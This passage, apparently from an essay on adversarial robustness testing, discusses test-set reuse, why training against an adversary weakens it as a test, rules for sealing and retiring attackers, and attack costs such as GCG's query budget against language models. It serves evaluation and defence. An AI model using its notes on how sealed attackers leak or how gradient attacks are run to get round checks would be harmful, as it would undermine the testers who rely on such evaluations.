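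In practice, reusing a test set has done less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. Contestants saw their scores on a public part of the test set throughout, but their scores on the private part stayed hidden until the end. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would have been lower. The two scores were usually very close, even in a competition with 35,000 entries. Among the best entries, the difference was typically under one percentage point.

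The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, or test halves that weren't a random split of the same data. One public test set had 90 examples, and another competition used brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs et al. suggest a reasonable minimum of 10,000 test examples, though they can't exclude mild overfitting elsewhere. Attack tests are often far smaller. The searches by He et al. covered 40 task pairs, so choosing among many models by a score from such a small test would be riskier than it was on Kaggle.

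### Why training on an adversary is different

Kaggle's contestants received one score per entry and never saw the correct labels for the public test examples. A developer who trains on an adversary gives the defender the attacks, often thousands, and the right response to each. This is like training on Kaggle's public test examples with their labels, after which the public score would no longer measure how well a model handles new examples.

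Hiding the labels would not solve the whole problem. Kaggle's public and private examples normally came from the same source, so an honest score on one estimated the score on the other. An attack test is meant to estimate performance against the worst attacker allowed, but new attacks from the training adversary, however many, are not a sample of other attackers. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a change in the data may now be a more pressing danger than test-set reuse. A new attacker also changes the data, and chooses the changes that do the most harm.

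Training can also weaken an adversarial test, whereas it can't change the photographs in an ordinary test set. Training on FGSM, for example, scrambled the classifiers' gradients, which the attack uses to find adversarial examples.

Given Roelofs and colleagues' finding, choosing among versions by their score against one attacker probably won't distort the estimate for that attacker much if the test is large enough. But a large test doesn't make the score a better guide to any other attacker.

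### Keeping a test valid

Thresholdout's budget suggests how to ration an adversary, although its mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to one. When a defender passes, testers can report the pass in a word and reveal almost nothing. When it fails, the developers need the details in order to fix the fault, and handing them over uses up the attacker as a test. Four working rules follow:

1. Different people should build the defender and the attackers that judge it. The attack team should choose its own methods, data and starting model, since two teams that begin from the same model may miss the same weaknesses.
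2. The attack team should seal its final attackers. Until the developers have frozen the model, they should receive no attacks, code or task-by-task scores. Qi and colleagues did something similar with two public benchmarks, which they kept out of the development of their attack and used only for its final evaluation.
3. Once an attacker's results have influenced training, the team should retire it as a measure of robustness, along with its earlier versions and any attackers that grew out of it. It remains useful for checking that old faults haven't returned.
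4. The published report should list which attackers contributed to training, which helped to choose between versions and which did neither. It should also give each attacker's budget, number of attempts and relation to the others.

The details of a sealed attacker can leak. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A sealed attacker should meet the same conditions. Developers who submit dozens of versions and receive a detailed score each time may work out what the sealed attacker does, so the attack team should limit the feedback and have a replacement ready.

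### The cost of fresh attackers

New attackers can require a lot of computation. In the nine rounds of Go, attacking took far more computation than defending. GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of about 20 tokens. Other attacks need little computation, such as those on the humanoid players, which took hours to train on an ordinary computer.

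A team can save money by running the cheapest tests first. If a replay of old attacks breaks the defender, the repair has failed and the team doesn't need to train a new attacker. Only the final candidate needs that more expensive test. Even if an attack is too expensive for the developer, who has full access to the model, it may not be too expensive for outsiders, because the developer can't know whether they have a cheaper method.

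A more serious objection is that the results are hard to compare. If every defender faces its own attacker, a lower attack success rate may reflect a better defence or an unlucky attacker. A fixed public set of attacks avoids this problem and is still useful for comparing models that haven't trained on it.

Testers can still compare defenders to some extent if they fix the procedure for training attackers instead of the attacks themselves. Each defender then faces a new attacker trained by the same algorithm, for the same number of steps, from the same number of starting points, and is scored on its worst result. But developers can train against any test that stays fixed long enough to rank defenders, including a procedure, as they did with FGSM. So although testers need a fixed procedure for ranking, they also need at least one attacker from outside it to support a claim of robustness.

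Not every system needs that second kind of evidence. Pinto and colleagues trained robots against an adversary to prepare them for slippery floors and heavier bodies rather than for sabotage. If a robot will face only changes like these, tests that vary friction and weight measure the robustness it needs and take much less effort.
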